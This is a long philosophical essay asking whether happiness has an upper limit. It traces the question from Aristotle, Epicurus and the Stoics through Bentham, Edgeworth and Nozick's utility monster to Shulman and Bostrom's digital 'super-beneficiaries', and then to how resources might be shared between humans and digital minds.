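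Aristotle wanted happiness to be a good that nothing could improve, and also an activity that some people do better than others, but he left open how it could be both. Aquinas solves this problem by giving the first property to the object of happiness, God, and the second to a person's enjoyment of God. He adds that other goods cannot increase the happiness of the blessed, and quotes Augustine's remark that someone who knows God and other things is no happier for knowing the other things. God therefore passes the test in Plato's *Philebus*, and some people can still be happier than others.

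The third argument still has some force. A less happy soul in heaven might want to enjoy God as much as its neighbor does, and then its desire would not be at rest. Aquinas replies only that such a soul lacks no desirable good, since it has the infinite good. He could have taken a better answer from Aristotle, who thought that people want good things while remaining what they are. The younger sister may be entirely happy with her own reading of the novel, without wishing to be her sister.

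His solution also sets no maximum for enjoyment. The object enjoyed is the best there is, but the article does not imply that anyone enjoys it as much as possible. If one soul can be better disposed than another, a still better disposed soul might always be possible.

### Hobbes and the progress of desire

In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners* in *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) denies that there is a final aim or highest good of the kind the "old moral philosophers" described. He defines happiness, or "felicity", as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another," rather than the rest of a satisfied mind. Getting one thing is only a step towards the next. Callicles had praised a similar life as the one he wanted, but Hobbes is describing how everyone lives.

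Hobbes argues that a man whose desires had come to an end could no more live than one whose senses and imagination had stopped. This is a fair objection to a happiness that consists in wanting nothing. It is much weaker against Aristotle, because something can be the final purpose of desire without making desire stop. A woman who plays the piano for its own sake does not play in order to get anything else, but she still wants to go on playing, and tomorrow she will want to play again.

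He also argues that people want to secure their future enjoyment as well as to enjoy something once, so he attributes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that stops only at death. In his view, people do not always hope for a "more intensive delight" than they already have, and they may be content with moderate power, but they need more to protect what they have. For example, a farmer with a good stream may buy the field above his own so that nobody can divert the water, and then have a longer boundary to defend.

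Epicurus also worried about security, and recommended wanting less. Hobbes could reply that a neighbor may take even a man's bread and water. But this argument holds only where there is danger. If the farmer were sure of his stream, he would not need the upper field, unless he then turned to fame or pleasure, like the kings Hobbes describes.

Hobbes openly argues against one ancient premise, that there is a final end in which desire comes to rest. He does not argue that happiness can keep rising. A man could satisfy one desire after another for sixty years and be equally happy in each year. Hobbes also limits his claim to "the felicity of this life" and mentions the joys of heaven later in the chapter, so he does not challenge Aquinas's account of the blessed.

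### Bentham's pounds and pence

Jeremy Bentham treated happiness as a quantity that can keep growing. In the *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he writes that the value of a pleasure to a person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. He also considers whether the pleasure tends to lead to more pleasures or to pains. But as Quinn notes in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), Bentham admitted that these two tendencies belong to the act that causes the pleasure, not to the pleasure itself.

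Quinn also quotes a note in which Bentham says that happiness is made up only of pleasures and exemptions from pain, "As of a pound, pence." Aristotle had refused to count happiness as one good among others, so a small extra good could not be added to it. On Bentham's view, an extra good adds to happiness as a penny adds to a sum of money, which has no natural maximum and no point at which it is complete.

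Bentham knew that the comparison was imperfect. In his manuscripts he wrote that money, unlike pleasure, has parts one can count, and in an essay on lotteries he found it hard to weigh a pleasure valuable mainly for its intensity against one valuable mainly for its duration.

He was writing for legislators, which helps explain why he included duration. A judge who sentences one thief to two years in prison and another to four assumes that four years are worse. Plotinus would have to say that the second thief is no more miserable in his fourth year than in his first, unless prison gradually breaks him. That could be true, but it wouldn't help the judge decide how long a sentence should be.

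Bentham's list still allows for a limit, since pleasure could have a maximum intensity, as Epicurus thought. Bentham gives no argument against Epicurus or Plotinus in his chapter on measurement. His calculation omits the ancient premise that a happy life is complete and so cannot gain from another pleasure or another year. The economist Jevons later copied out Bentham's four circumstances in *The Theory of Political Economy* and thought that we must "undoubtedly" accept them.

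### Edgeworth and the capacity for pleasure

The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth (1845–1926) turned this idea into mathematics. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), defines the greatest happiness as the greatest possible total of the number of people enjoying something, multiplied by how long they enjoy it and how much. In symbols, it is the largest value of

∫∫∫ *dp dt dn*

where *dp* is a just noticeable increase in pleasure, *dt* an instant of time and *dn* one sentient individual. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) he imagined an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment, with a needle sometimes "springing up towards infinity." The happiness of a period would be the area under the curve.

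Plotinus rejected this addition. Edgeworth needs pleasures at different times, and in different people, to be measurable on one scale. He states this as an axiom. He acknowledges that there are objections but doesn't answer them, offering his principles of measurement as practical ones, "not as proof against metaphysical subtleties."

Edgeworth also thought that some individuals have a greater capacity for happiness. They get more pleasure than others from the same means, such as food or money, and also more from the same *increase* in means. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces this idea to Edgeworth's first book, published in 1877, where the formula for an individual's pleasure is

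pleasure = *k* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*β*))

Here *y* is the amount of stimulus the individual receives, *β* is the least amount that gives any pleasure, and *k* is the individual's capacity. The function *f* rises more and more slowly, because an extra loaf gives less pleasure to someone who already has plenty.

Suppose that Ada has a capacity of 2 and Ben a capacity of 1, that *β* is one loaf, and that *f* is the logarithm to base 2, so each doubling of a person's loaves adds the same amount to that person's pleasure. If they split twelve loaves equally, their total pleasure is about 7.75. If Ada gets eight and Ben four, it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, the maximum. Edgeworth's rule is to give each loaf to whoever will gain most from it, so people of equal capacity get equal shares and people with more capacity get more. In a famine, he adds, even people of unequal capacity should get nearly equal shares,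 because no refinement of pleasure can make up for starvation.

*f* sets no limit, even though each extra loaf adds less than the one before, because a logarithm rises without bound. With 1,024 loaves Ada reaches 20, and with about a million she reaches 40. Edgeworth admits that beyond some point extra means might bring only pain, but he considers this improbable. He returns to the possibility when he discusses emigration, where he imagines a people who have so much that they would be happier with less and would therefore take in immigrants. He does not discuss Epicurus's argument for a limit in either place.

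He drew harsh conclusions from the theory. He thought capacity rose with evolution, and wrote that a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, was never meant "to count for one." He extended the argument to human beings, using supposed differences in capacity to defend privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He also argued that, ideally, people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and the rest should have none, though he warned against acting on this without the highest scientific certainty.

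Baccini argues that a eugenic purpose shaped the theory from the start, whereas Peter Newman, an earlier historian of economics, thought Edgeworth had imposed Social Darwinism on a harmless utilitarian framework. Baccini is probably right about Edgeworth's motives, but the formula does not require ranking people. A reader who thinks men and women have the same capacity can give them the same *k*, which yields equal shares. Edgeworth admitted that people could distinguish capacities only roughly.

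Aquinas had also held that some people are better disposed than others to enjoy the same good. But for him that good is God, who is infinite, so one soul's greater enjoyment leaves no less for others. Edgeworth is distributing scarce means, so when Ada gets her eighth loaf, Ben goes without it.

### The utility monster

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) used an extreme version of Ada as an objection to utilitarianism. As Barta (2021) explains in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Nozick imagines "utility monsters" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), who gain enormously more from any sacrifice people make than those people lose. If utilitarians want the largest total of well-being, it seems that they must sacrifice everyone to the monster.

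Suppose a loaf of bread is worth 100 units to the monster and 1 to anybody else. As long as this holds, every loaf should go to the monster. But if the monster's well-being could not exceed 1,000 units, it would reach that limit after ten loaves, and the eleventh should go to someone else. For the objection to work, the monster's well-being must have no ceiling, or one too high for all the bread in the world to reach.

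Barta distinguishes several kinds of utility monster. Nozick's original kind always gains more than anyone else from the next unit of goods. Another kind resembles a race of giants who get twice as much nourishment from a pound of food as a race of miniature humans. The giants are fed first, but once they have enough, everyone else can eat. Barta illustrates the original kind with a man whose implant empties his stomach as he eats, so that he never feels full, much as Callicles' leaking jar can never be filled.

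Barta thinks we can dismiss monsters whose happiness has no limit, because satisfying them would take infinite goods and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This misses the difficulty, because utilitarianism only has to require people to give the monster their next loaf, which they can do as long as they have one.

Nozick took the assumption that well-being is unlimited from his utilitarian opponents to embarrass them, and he did not need to believe it himself. An Epicurean could have rejected it by arguing that a utility monster free from pain and fear has nothing to gain from our bread, but utilitarians had long since given up that answer.

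Derek Parfit suggested another one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He doubted that we can imagine a life millions of times better than ours, which the example requires. Suppose five million people each have a life worth 10, and would lose all of it if the monster took everything they had. The monster's life must then improve by more than 50 million to make up for the loss, which is over five million times the value of one of theirs. It is very hard to say what the monster would feel in such a life, even though we can easily write down the number.

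Parfit's doubt is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the example. People who find the monster repulsive are probably picturing a greedy man at a large table, whose dinner could not be worth so much. But the doubt does not restore the ancient limit. Epicurus argued that pleasure must stop increasing once all pain is gone, because there is nothing left to remove. Parfit points out only that we cannot imagine what lies far above us, which does not make it impossible, just as people can enjoy novels even though a dog cannot imagine doing so.

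The doubt is also weaker if the monster lives for a very long time, as a digital mind might. A being that was ten times as happy as we are and lived for a hundred thousand human lifetimes would have a million times our lifetime total of happiness, and its days would be much easier to imagine. Plotinus would have answered that it was never more than ten times as happy as we are.

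## Whether a limit on happiness rules out super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom think people may one day build minds rather like Nozick's utility monster. They find that name pejorative and speak instead of a super-beneficiary, "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources." (A being whose interests count for more because of its higher moral status is something else, which they call a super-patient.)

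Under this definition, a super-beneficiary does not have to be happier than anyone else. Suppose that happiness has a ceiling of 10, and that Irene has a happiness level of 8 and lives on 40,000 dollars a year. A digital mind has the same level of happiness, but its hardware and electricity cost 40 dollars a year, so it is a thousand times as efficient as Irene at turning money into happiness. Raising it to the ceiling would make it 1,250 times as efficient, so nearly all of its advantage comes from being cheaper to support. Even a low limit on happiness therefore cannot show that super-beneficiaries are impossible, though it can rule out some ways of becoming one.

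*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term "super-beneficiaries" more narrowly, for beings whose individual capacity for welfare is vastly greater than a human's. A limit on happiness is a much more serious obstacle to super-beneficiaries of this kind.

### The nine paths

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being out of resources than people do. Two of them, reproductive capacity and a low cost of living, concern how many minds there could be and how few resources each would need. Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that reproductive capacity does not belong on the list, since outnumbering humans would not make any individual mind more efficient.

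Two more paths concern preferences. Designers could give a mind preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars, or preferences stronger than any human's, though Shulman and Bostrom admit that strength is hard to compare between minds. These paths matter most if well-being consists in getting what one wants, which Epicurus, the Stoics and Aristotle did not believe. Epicurus did recommend wanting only what is easy to get, so he might have admired a mind content with fourteen stars, but only if it also felt no pain or fear.

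The other five paths concern how well a single life can go. For each, the question is whether it could make one mind happier than the happiest possible human. None of the ancient philosophers considered digital minds, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss only an Aristotelian view, so the verdicts below are inferences from the doctrines.

| Path | What would change | Epicurus | The Stoics | Aristotle |
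|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective speed | More experience in each calendar year | No | No | No |
| Hedonic skew | More of life spent in pleasant states | No | No | Slightly, if pain no longer interrupts what the mind does |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures stronger than any human brain can produce | No | No | Only if better activity comes with them |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, virtue, friendship or achievement | No | No | Yes |
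| Mind scale | A bigger mind | Probably not | No | Yes, if it thinks better |

### Living faster

Computer chips run millions of times faster than human neurons fire. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a digital mind with enough hardware could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. It could then use extra money to buy more subjective years, which rich people can do only to a small extent.

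Running a mind faster gives it more subjective time without making it happier at any moment. A mind that lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, at a happiness level of 10, never rises above 10, though its total for the year is 10,000 instead of 10. Whether Epicurus would count this as a gain depends on how we read his remark about limited and unlimited time. On Sedley's reading, the fast mind is a thousand times better off over the year. But if more time at the limit is worth nothing, speed does not help a mind that is already tranquil.

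The Stoics would say that extra years of life add nothing to happiness, though a sage might reasonably choose them. Aristotle gives more support to the idea that longer life is a benefit, since he thought a brave man loses something great by dying. He also thought happiness requires a complete life, and a mind running about a thousand times faster than a human one could live through eighty years of experience in about a month.

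Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, challenges this path without relying on any ancient doctrine. He accepts that a longer pain is worse, but argues that this depends on its length by the clock, not how long it feels. On one theory, time sometimes seems to slow down because people's thoughts speed up relative to events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour thought the car took five minutes to stop, when it took seconds. If that is all felt duration amounts to, Mogensen sees no reason why it should make a pain worse, or presumably a pleasure better. The fast mind would then get only one year's worth of pleasure from its thousand felt years.

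The view that only clock time matters is hard to accept in a case that Mogensen discusses. Scientists record all of a woman's brain activity from birth to death and then run exact digital copies of her life, some over decades and some in under an hour. Each copy has the same childhood, friendships and headaches. On this view, if she lived for eighty years, the pleasures of a copy run in one hour are worth about 1/700,000 as much as hers.

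Mogensen imagines a mind that feels one unchanging pain for a second, and another that feels the same pain for two. Neither could tell its situation from the other's at any moment, yet the second is worse off. Two experiences can therefore differ in how bad they are even if the minds having them can't tell them apart in this way. This undermines the common inference that the copies must be equally well off because none of them can tell how fast it is running. The example does not show that clock time is what matters, because someone who counts subjective time can agree that the second mind goes through more pain. Mogensen presents the argument as a challenge to find a better theory of felt duration, and allows that one may exist.

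### Stronger pleasures

According to Shulman and Bostrom, evolution has made pleasure scarce for humans. Hunger regulates the enjoyment of food, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures. Hedonic skew is their term for loosening these restrictions so that a mind spends more of its time in pleasant states that people already know. Epicurus has no reason to call this impossible, since a mind without hunger, boredom or fear would be at the limit he sets on pleasure all day.

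Hedonic range is a more ambitious possibility, because it involves pleasures stronger than any a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom think evolution gives some reason to expect that such pleasures are possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating matters as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineers could build minds with pleasures as strong as those pains.

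Epicurus would reply that a stronger sensation only varies the pleasure of someone who is already free from pain. A thirsty man enjoys the first cup of water and not the fifth, and Epicurus took such cases as a sign that pleasure has a natural limit. But the evolutionary account is awkward for him because it offers another explanation. Perhaps human brains stop rewarding us for drinking once more water would do us no good. In that case an engineer could remove the mechanism, and a mind might enjoy its hundredth cup as keenly as its first without being thirsty.

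In an essay for Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. They add that human brains are all much alike, so nobody knows how much pleasure other kinds of minds could feel. They suspect Russell of exaggerating, and people may be poor at putting numbers on remembered feelings. Still, these reports are better evidence against Epicurus than speculation about future minds, since his theory implies that Russell at his happiest felt no more pleasure than someone resting contentedly.

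Mathers has a different reason for doubting that one mind's best pleasure can be more intense than another's. There is no obvious way to compare intensities between minds, and one of the better proposals implies that every conscious mind has the same maximum. But a commenter pointed out that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as that person's best pleasure, and another's 40 times. No rescaling could then make both their best pleasures and their worst pains equal. Mathers agreed that this probably rules out the simple version of the proposal.

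### The gap below the ceiling

The best recent defense of Epicurus's limit is a draft paper by Knutsson (2022), who argues that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. An undisturbed experience, in this sense, has no pain, boredom, effort, envy or loneliness in it, nor any feeling that something ought to be better.

The usual objection is an example like O'Keefe's, in which he imagines being warm, full and not thirsty, and then eating a small piece of delicious dark chocolate, which surely makes him feel better than before. Knutsson replies that O'Keefe was probably somewhat disturbed to begin with. His foot may have been too warm in its shoe, or he may have been slightly restless, and people stop noticing discomforts they have grown used to. Knutsson always notices some disturbance when paying attention, and so do some acquaintances with a background in philosophy,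 although one reports noticing none during meditation.

If this reply counted every improvement as proof of an earlier disturbance, no example could refute the theory. Knutsson mentions an argument of that kind but does not rely on it, and claims only that examples like the chocolate leave the question open. That seems fair, since the reports come from a few people who had already thought about the topic and cannot establish how other people feel.

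This defense of the ceiling also implies that people are further below it. If nobody has ever been completely undisturbed, a completely undisturbed digital mind would be better off at any given moment than any human has ever been. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly calls a completely undisturbed state "plausibly the hedonic ceiling" and thinks people rarely or never reach it while awake.

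If happiness has a ceiling *C* and a person's level is *h*, a digital mind can be happier than that person by at most *C* − *h* at any time. With a ceiling of 10, the gap could be at most 0.1 for a tranquil philosopher at 9.9, but as large as 8 for someone with severe chronic pain at 2. A ceiling therefore limits the gap without eliminating it, and the gap can be larger for people who are less happy.

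Epicurus thought most people could reach the limit of happiness. Shulman and Bostrom expect technology to improve human moods, but they warn that this might require brain surgery or complicated drugs, and that more radical changes could destroy a person's identity. Aristotle would have understood someone who refused to reach the limit if it meant giving up most of what makes him who he is.

Knutsson also believes that no experience is positively good, though the main argument does not require this. For Epicurus, the undisturbed mind would enjoy the greatest possible pleasure. On Knutsson's view, there would merely be nothing wrong with how it feels, so it would be better off than us only because it avoids the disturbances we experience.

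### Bigger minds

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom consider one argument for a ceiling, that pleasure may be as intense as it can be once it takes up all of a mind's attention. They answer that a larger, "more conscious" mind might still contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience. Bostrom had already separated the amount of experience from its quality in *Quantity of experience* (2006), where he argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one, and that in some unusual cases the number could be a fraction.

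Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, develops the idea for a single mind. When a woman who could see with only one eye gains sight in the other, her field of vision grows without shrinking anything she could already see. Trammell thinks the whole field of experience can differ in size in the same way. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if the aches are equally intense. A mind with a larger field could therefore feel more pleasure than we do without feeling it more intensely in any part of the field.

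Epicurus does not discuss this, but he could answer that a creature's pleasure is complete when all of it is free from pain, whatever its size. On Konstan's reading, a man whose pleasure is at 100 per cent has no part still in pain. A mind a thousand times his size could not exceed 100 per cent either.

This fits Epicurus's claim to rival Zeus, which does not depend on Zeus's size. It also lets Epicurus say that a one-armed man without pain has reached the same limit as his neighbors. Trammell thinks that someone who has lost an arm may have a smaller field of bodily feeling, and so may deserve proportionally less concern when something affects the whole body, such as an ice bath. The same reasoning has the unpleasant consequence that this person's limit would be slightly lower than everyone else's, even when nothing hurt.

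The answer is harder to accept when minds divide. If surgeons cut the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient seems to have two streams of experience instead of one. Trammell estimates that putting the patient in an ice bath would then be 0.99 times as bad as before, since each stream is half the size. Bob Fischer, who compares the welfare of different species at the research group Rethink Priorities, thinks it would be almost twice as bad, because each half can suffer nearly as much as the whole.

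If pleasure is a matter of proportion, Epicurus has to agree with Fischer. Engineers could divide one large mind at a level of 10 into a thousand small ones, each also at 10, and anyone who adds up well-being across minds would have to count this as a thousandfold gain. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than the cost of building a mind, the greatest total would come from building very many tiny minds. An Epicurean ceiling is the extreme case, in which welfare does not grow with size at all, so anyone trying to maximize total welfare would have reason to build as many small minds as possible and no reason to build giant ones.

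### A mind that never does wrong

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to do what is right. It would remain "impeccably sinless", whereas every adult human ends up with "a foul record of infractions."

If such a digital mind had perfect virtue, the Stoics would have to call it as happy as Zeus, though no happier than a human sage. But they doubted that there had been more than a handful of sages, if any, and they counted everyone else as unhappy. So even though their theory allows nobody to be happier than a sage, this mind might be completely happy and every actual human being miserable, which is the widest possible gap in happiness.

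A Stoic would first ask why the mind never did wrong. Software that cannot lie only because its makers block every false sentence is no more virtuous than a man who repays a debt out of habit. The mind would have to understand why its choices were right and keep that understanding under any pressure. Being virtuous from the start would not count against it, since the Stoics thought the gods were too. The Stoics might have disagreed about whether it mattered that someone could reprogram the mind, as Chrysippus and Cleanthes disagreed about whether a sage could lose his virtue.

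The idea of efficiency applies poorly to this case because, once the mind exists, further resources such as hardware cannot increase its well-being, just as money cannot make a sage happier. But building the mind would use resources to bring a completely happy being into existence.

### Flourishing beyond the human

The Aristotelian view that Shulman and Bostrom describe is that a being flourishes to the degree that it achieves its end, or realizes its essential nature. They think a digital mind could have an end in whatever sense people do, either because its creators intended one or because of the process that shaped it. Such a mind could flourish at least as much as we do, and probably "somewhat beyond" that. They find it "less clear" how to understand "radically superhuman flourishing."

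If a being's flourishing depends only on how fully it realizes its nature, no being can flourish more than one that realizes its nature completely. A mind made only to sort mail, and which sorts it perfectly, would have achieved its end completely, and even a god could do no better by that measure. The mind would also be flourishing more than nearly every human, which is hard to believe.

Aristotle avoids this result because he compares the activities as well as how successfully they are done. He says that an ox cannot be happy, however good an ox it is, and the same would probably be true of a mind that could only sort mail or only feel bliss. He places the gods, who contemplate without tiring, at the other end. This gives him a model of superhuman flourishing, and a digital mind would come closer to it than we do if it understood more and never had to rest. But he does not say how much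 happier a god is than a philosopher, and his theory gives no way to calculate it, so it supports the claim that some digital minds could be happier than people, but not any particular multiple.

Many philosophers today think well-being consists of several distinct goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have more of each. For example, they might sustain more and deeper friendships than we can, or pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing interest. Aristotle thought too many friends were a hindrance, but that may be because humans have limited time for them. A mind that could give a thousand friends its full attention might not have this problem.

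A better objection from Mathers is that the best life may need a balance of goods. A mind that never gets bored with geometry has little reason to stop and talk to a friend, so it could be far ahead of us in one good and behind us in the others. Designers could presumably build a mind that wanted some of each good, so the objection counts more against maximizing a single good than against superhuman lives in general.

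### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. One question asked how much of the total welfare of digital minds, ten years after the first one was created, would come from minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Participants were to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

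The most common answer was 0 per cent. The median was 7.5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 23.1 per cent. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are especially likely or important, which makes the general skepticism more striking.

Few of the respondents' reasons involve a limit on happiness. Some respondents thought ten years was too short, or that companies would have no commercial reason to build super-beneficiaries. Others suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, which is closer to the ancient view. A few doubted that "1,000 times" a human's welfare means anything.

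Some respondents argued that the welfare of a digital mind has no clear upper limit, since it would be free of the biological constraints that limit ours. This would be a good reply to someone who thought human nerves set the limit, but Epicurus thought the limit followed from what pleasure is. If he was right, better hardware would not remove it. The respondents also argued that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Aristotle would more or less have agreed, but Epicurus would have had trouble with this, because by his account an insect without pain, if it feels anything, has reached the limit of its pleasure, just as a person without pain has.

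A ceiling on happiness would make a factor of 1,000 hard to reach by intensity alone. If the ceiling were 10 and typical people were at 5, no mind could be more than twice as well off as they are at any moment. To have 1,000 times their well-being in a calendar year, it would have to live at the ceiling and run 500 times as fast. Some respondents mentioned speed, but the argument from speed works only if more experienced time at the same level makes a life better.

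Other writers assume that beings much happier than humans are possible. Dickens (2025), in *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, calls them Welfareans and argues that a universe full of them would be far better than one full of humans. Dickens's stated premises are that value increases roughly in proportion to total welfare and that the human species is not special. Neither premise implies that a being can be much happier than a human at their happiest. If Epicurus was right, a universe of Welfareans would be no better than one with the same number of tranquil humans living equally long lives.

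In a comment on the essay, David Manheim questioned the first premise and denied that a billion repetitions of one wonderful experience are a billion times as good as one. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) had already argued for a physical limit, holding that the speed of light and the physics of information limit how much value our decisions can create. If they are right, well-being is not literally unlimited. But their limit could be billions of times higher than anything a human life contains, whereas Epicurus thought he could reach his limit with barley bread and water.

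## How resources would be shared if happiness had a limit

If everyone could be perfectly happy on barley bread and water, there might be enough for all, depending on how many people there are to feed and whether some of them need much more than bread.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources and nobody's well-being can exceed 10. A being's well-being rises in proportion to its resources until it reaches that limit. Clara, a human, needs 50 units to reach the limit, and a digital mind needs 1. Each unit therefore adds 0.2 to Clara's well-being or 10 to the mind's.

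If Clara and one digital mind are the only claimants, both reach the ceiling with 49 units left over, so Clara can keep her 50 units without lowering total well-being. Without the ceiling, anyone who wants the largest total should give the mind everything. Its well-being would then be 1,000, and moving one unit to Clara would lower it by 10 while raising hers by 0.2. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple utilitarian would have to treat super-beneficiaries in this way, and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful.

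### A hundred minds

Suppose there are 100 digital minds. Giving each of them one unit uses up the resources and produces 1,000 points of well-being in total, but Clara gets nothing. Giving Clara 50 units leaves enough for only 50 of the minds, and the total falls to 510. Nobody exceeds the ceiling in either case, but giving Clara 10 points of well-being takes 500 from the minds.

The ceiling limits how much each being can usefully receive but not how many beings there are, so conflict can still arise as their number grows. With up to 50 minds, everyone can reach the ceiling. With 51, someone who maximises the total will take one unit from Clara, and her level will fall to 9.8. With 75, she will have 25 units and a level of 5.

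Shulman and Bostrom expect the number of digital minds to grow quickly, because software is easy to copy and people can keep building hardware as long as the minds' work pays for it. Competition could then push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to keep a human alive. To illustrate, they suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

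Mathers points out that they give little evidence that digital minds will need so few resources, beyond their expectation that hardware costs will fall. If a digital mind needed 40 units to reach the ceiling, maximising the total would still leave Clara with nothing, but helping her would lower the total only from 25 to 22.5.

The 49 units left over when there was only one mind may also not be surplus if more minds can be built. Someone who can build them, and who thinks a larger total is always better, should use the 49 units to build 49 minds and then use Clara's 50 units to build 50 more. The philosopher Jan Narveson would have denied that there is any duty to do this, since he held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." But his view protects Clara only before the minds are built, because once all hundred exist, they too are individuals whom resources could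 make happy.

Maximising the total is only one way of dividing 100 units among Clara and 100 minds:

| Rule | Clara's units | Clara's level | The minds' levels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 0 | 10 each | 1,000 |
| Clara first | 50 | 10 | 10 for fifty, 0 for fifty | 510 |
| Equal resources | about 1 | 0.2 | 9.9 each | about 990 |
| Equal well-being | 33.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 each | about 673 |

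Equal resources are almost as bad for Clara as none. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income. Payments would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs, which is less than a human can live on. Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against people who do not receive them. A state can likewise give humans more if they need more than digital minds do.

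The last row is the extreme case of this idea. Even then, Clara's share depends on someone limiting the number of minds, because with a thousand of them everyone's level would be about 0.95. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair. They argue that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, we would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs.

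Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this nearly as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so rich. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the 90 per cent figure, and guesses that they expect extra resources to do less and less for people who are already well off.

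A limit on happiness would provide the missing explanation. In an economy of a million units, 0.01 per cent is 100 units, which is enough to make Clara and one other human as happy as they can be. The remaining 999,900 units could not make either of them happier. Without a limit, this is less certain, because a very rich civilisation might invent new and expensive ways to make humans happier, a possibility Bostrom had raised in earlier work.

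### Adding up happiness across individuals

The figures 1,000 and 510 are sums of different people's well-being. Epicurus, Aristotle and the Stoics asked how a person should live, and gave no rule for maximizing such a sum. Epicurus can tell a woman who has enough bread that she need not envy her richer neighbor, but he does not explain how an official should divide the bread between them.

Ancient philosophers still considered what people owe to strangers. Cicero discusses it at length in *On Duties*, a late work that mainly follows the Stoics. He writes that everyone should aim to make the benefit of each individual and the benefit of all the same. He concludes from this principle, which may sound utilitarian, that nobody may gain by harming someone else. A maximiser can take Clara's 50 units because fifty minds will gain more than she loses, but for Cicero, whatever the minds got by wronging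 her would not truly benefit them.

Lockwood (2022), in *The Partial Coherence of Cicero's De officiis*, associates the impartial standpoint, which gives one's own interests no special importance, with eighteenth-century philosophers such as Kant, Adam Smith and Bentham. How an Epicurean or a Stoic would divide the 100 units is therefore a modern question, and their answer has to be inferred.

### If resources make nobody happier

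The Stoics would reject the example's assumption that well-being rises with resources, since they counted food and money as preferred indifferents at most. Clara, if she is wise, is at 10 with no units at all, and the digital mind, if it is foolish, is as unhappy with 100 units as with 1. Since no being can turn resources into happiness, none can claim a larger share on the grounds that it does so better than others.

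But Clara seems to lose her claim too. If food makes no difference to her happiness, taking it from her does not seem to harm her.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Duties of Justice, Duties of Material Aid*, makes a similar objection to Cicero. Cicero thought that duties of justice, such as the duty not to attack or rob people, are strict and protect foreigners as much as fellow citizens. He thought duties of material aid are much looser and let people favor those close to them. Nussbaum thinks he accepted this partly because of the Stoic idea that a strong person does not need external things. But the Stoics also said that the sage is happy on the rack. If that is true, torture and slavery matter no more than poverty does. A Stoic who thinks Clara can do without bread must also think she can do without protection from anyone who would take it by force.

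A Stoic can reply that duties do not depend on making other people happier. Virtue consists in choosing well, and many choices are about how to share things. Cicero counts "assigning to each his own" as part of justice and describes a duty as an act for which one can give a persuasive reason. Clara's need for food is such a reason. Someone who steals her bread acts unjustly, and the injustice is bad for the thief even if Clara is as happy as before.

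Digital minds might have claims on the same basis. Cicero says that reason and speech hold the fellowship of the human race together, and a digital mind might have both. But he also says that we should consider another man's interests because he is a man.

This reply shows that Stoicism does not cancel every claim, but it gives little help in dividing the 100 units. Cicero quotes the poet Ennius, who compares showing a lost man the way to letting him light his lamp from yours. We owe even strangers the help we can give without loss. But Cicero says the needy are "infinitely great" in number and individuals have little, so people should keep enough to be generous to those close to them. If Clara owns 50 units, she may keep them although fifty minds go without. If the minds own all 100 units and need every one, this rule does not require them to give her any.

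The result therefore depends on who owned the resources to begin with, and Nussbaum finds Cicero's account of ownership thin and arbitrary. She asks why claims to property should not be provisional, so that we could weigh them against need. Cicero also says that a man who could prevent an injustice and does not is as much at fault as if he had deserted his parents or his country. Nussbaum sees no good reason to apply this principle to assault but not to hunger.

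Lockwood defends Cicero by arguing that duties depend on the situation, and that some can favor family and country while others extend to everyone. That may make Cicero consistent, but a Stoic judge would still have to decide between Clara and the minds without a formula.

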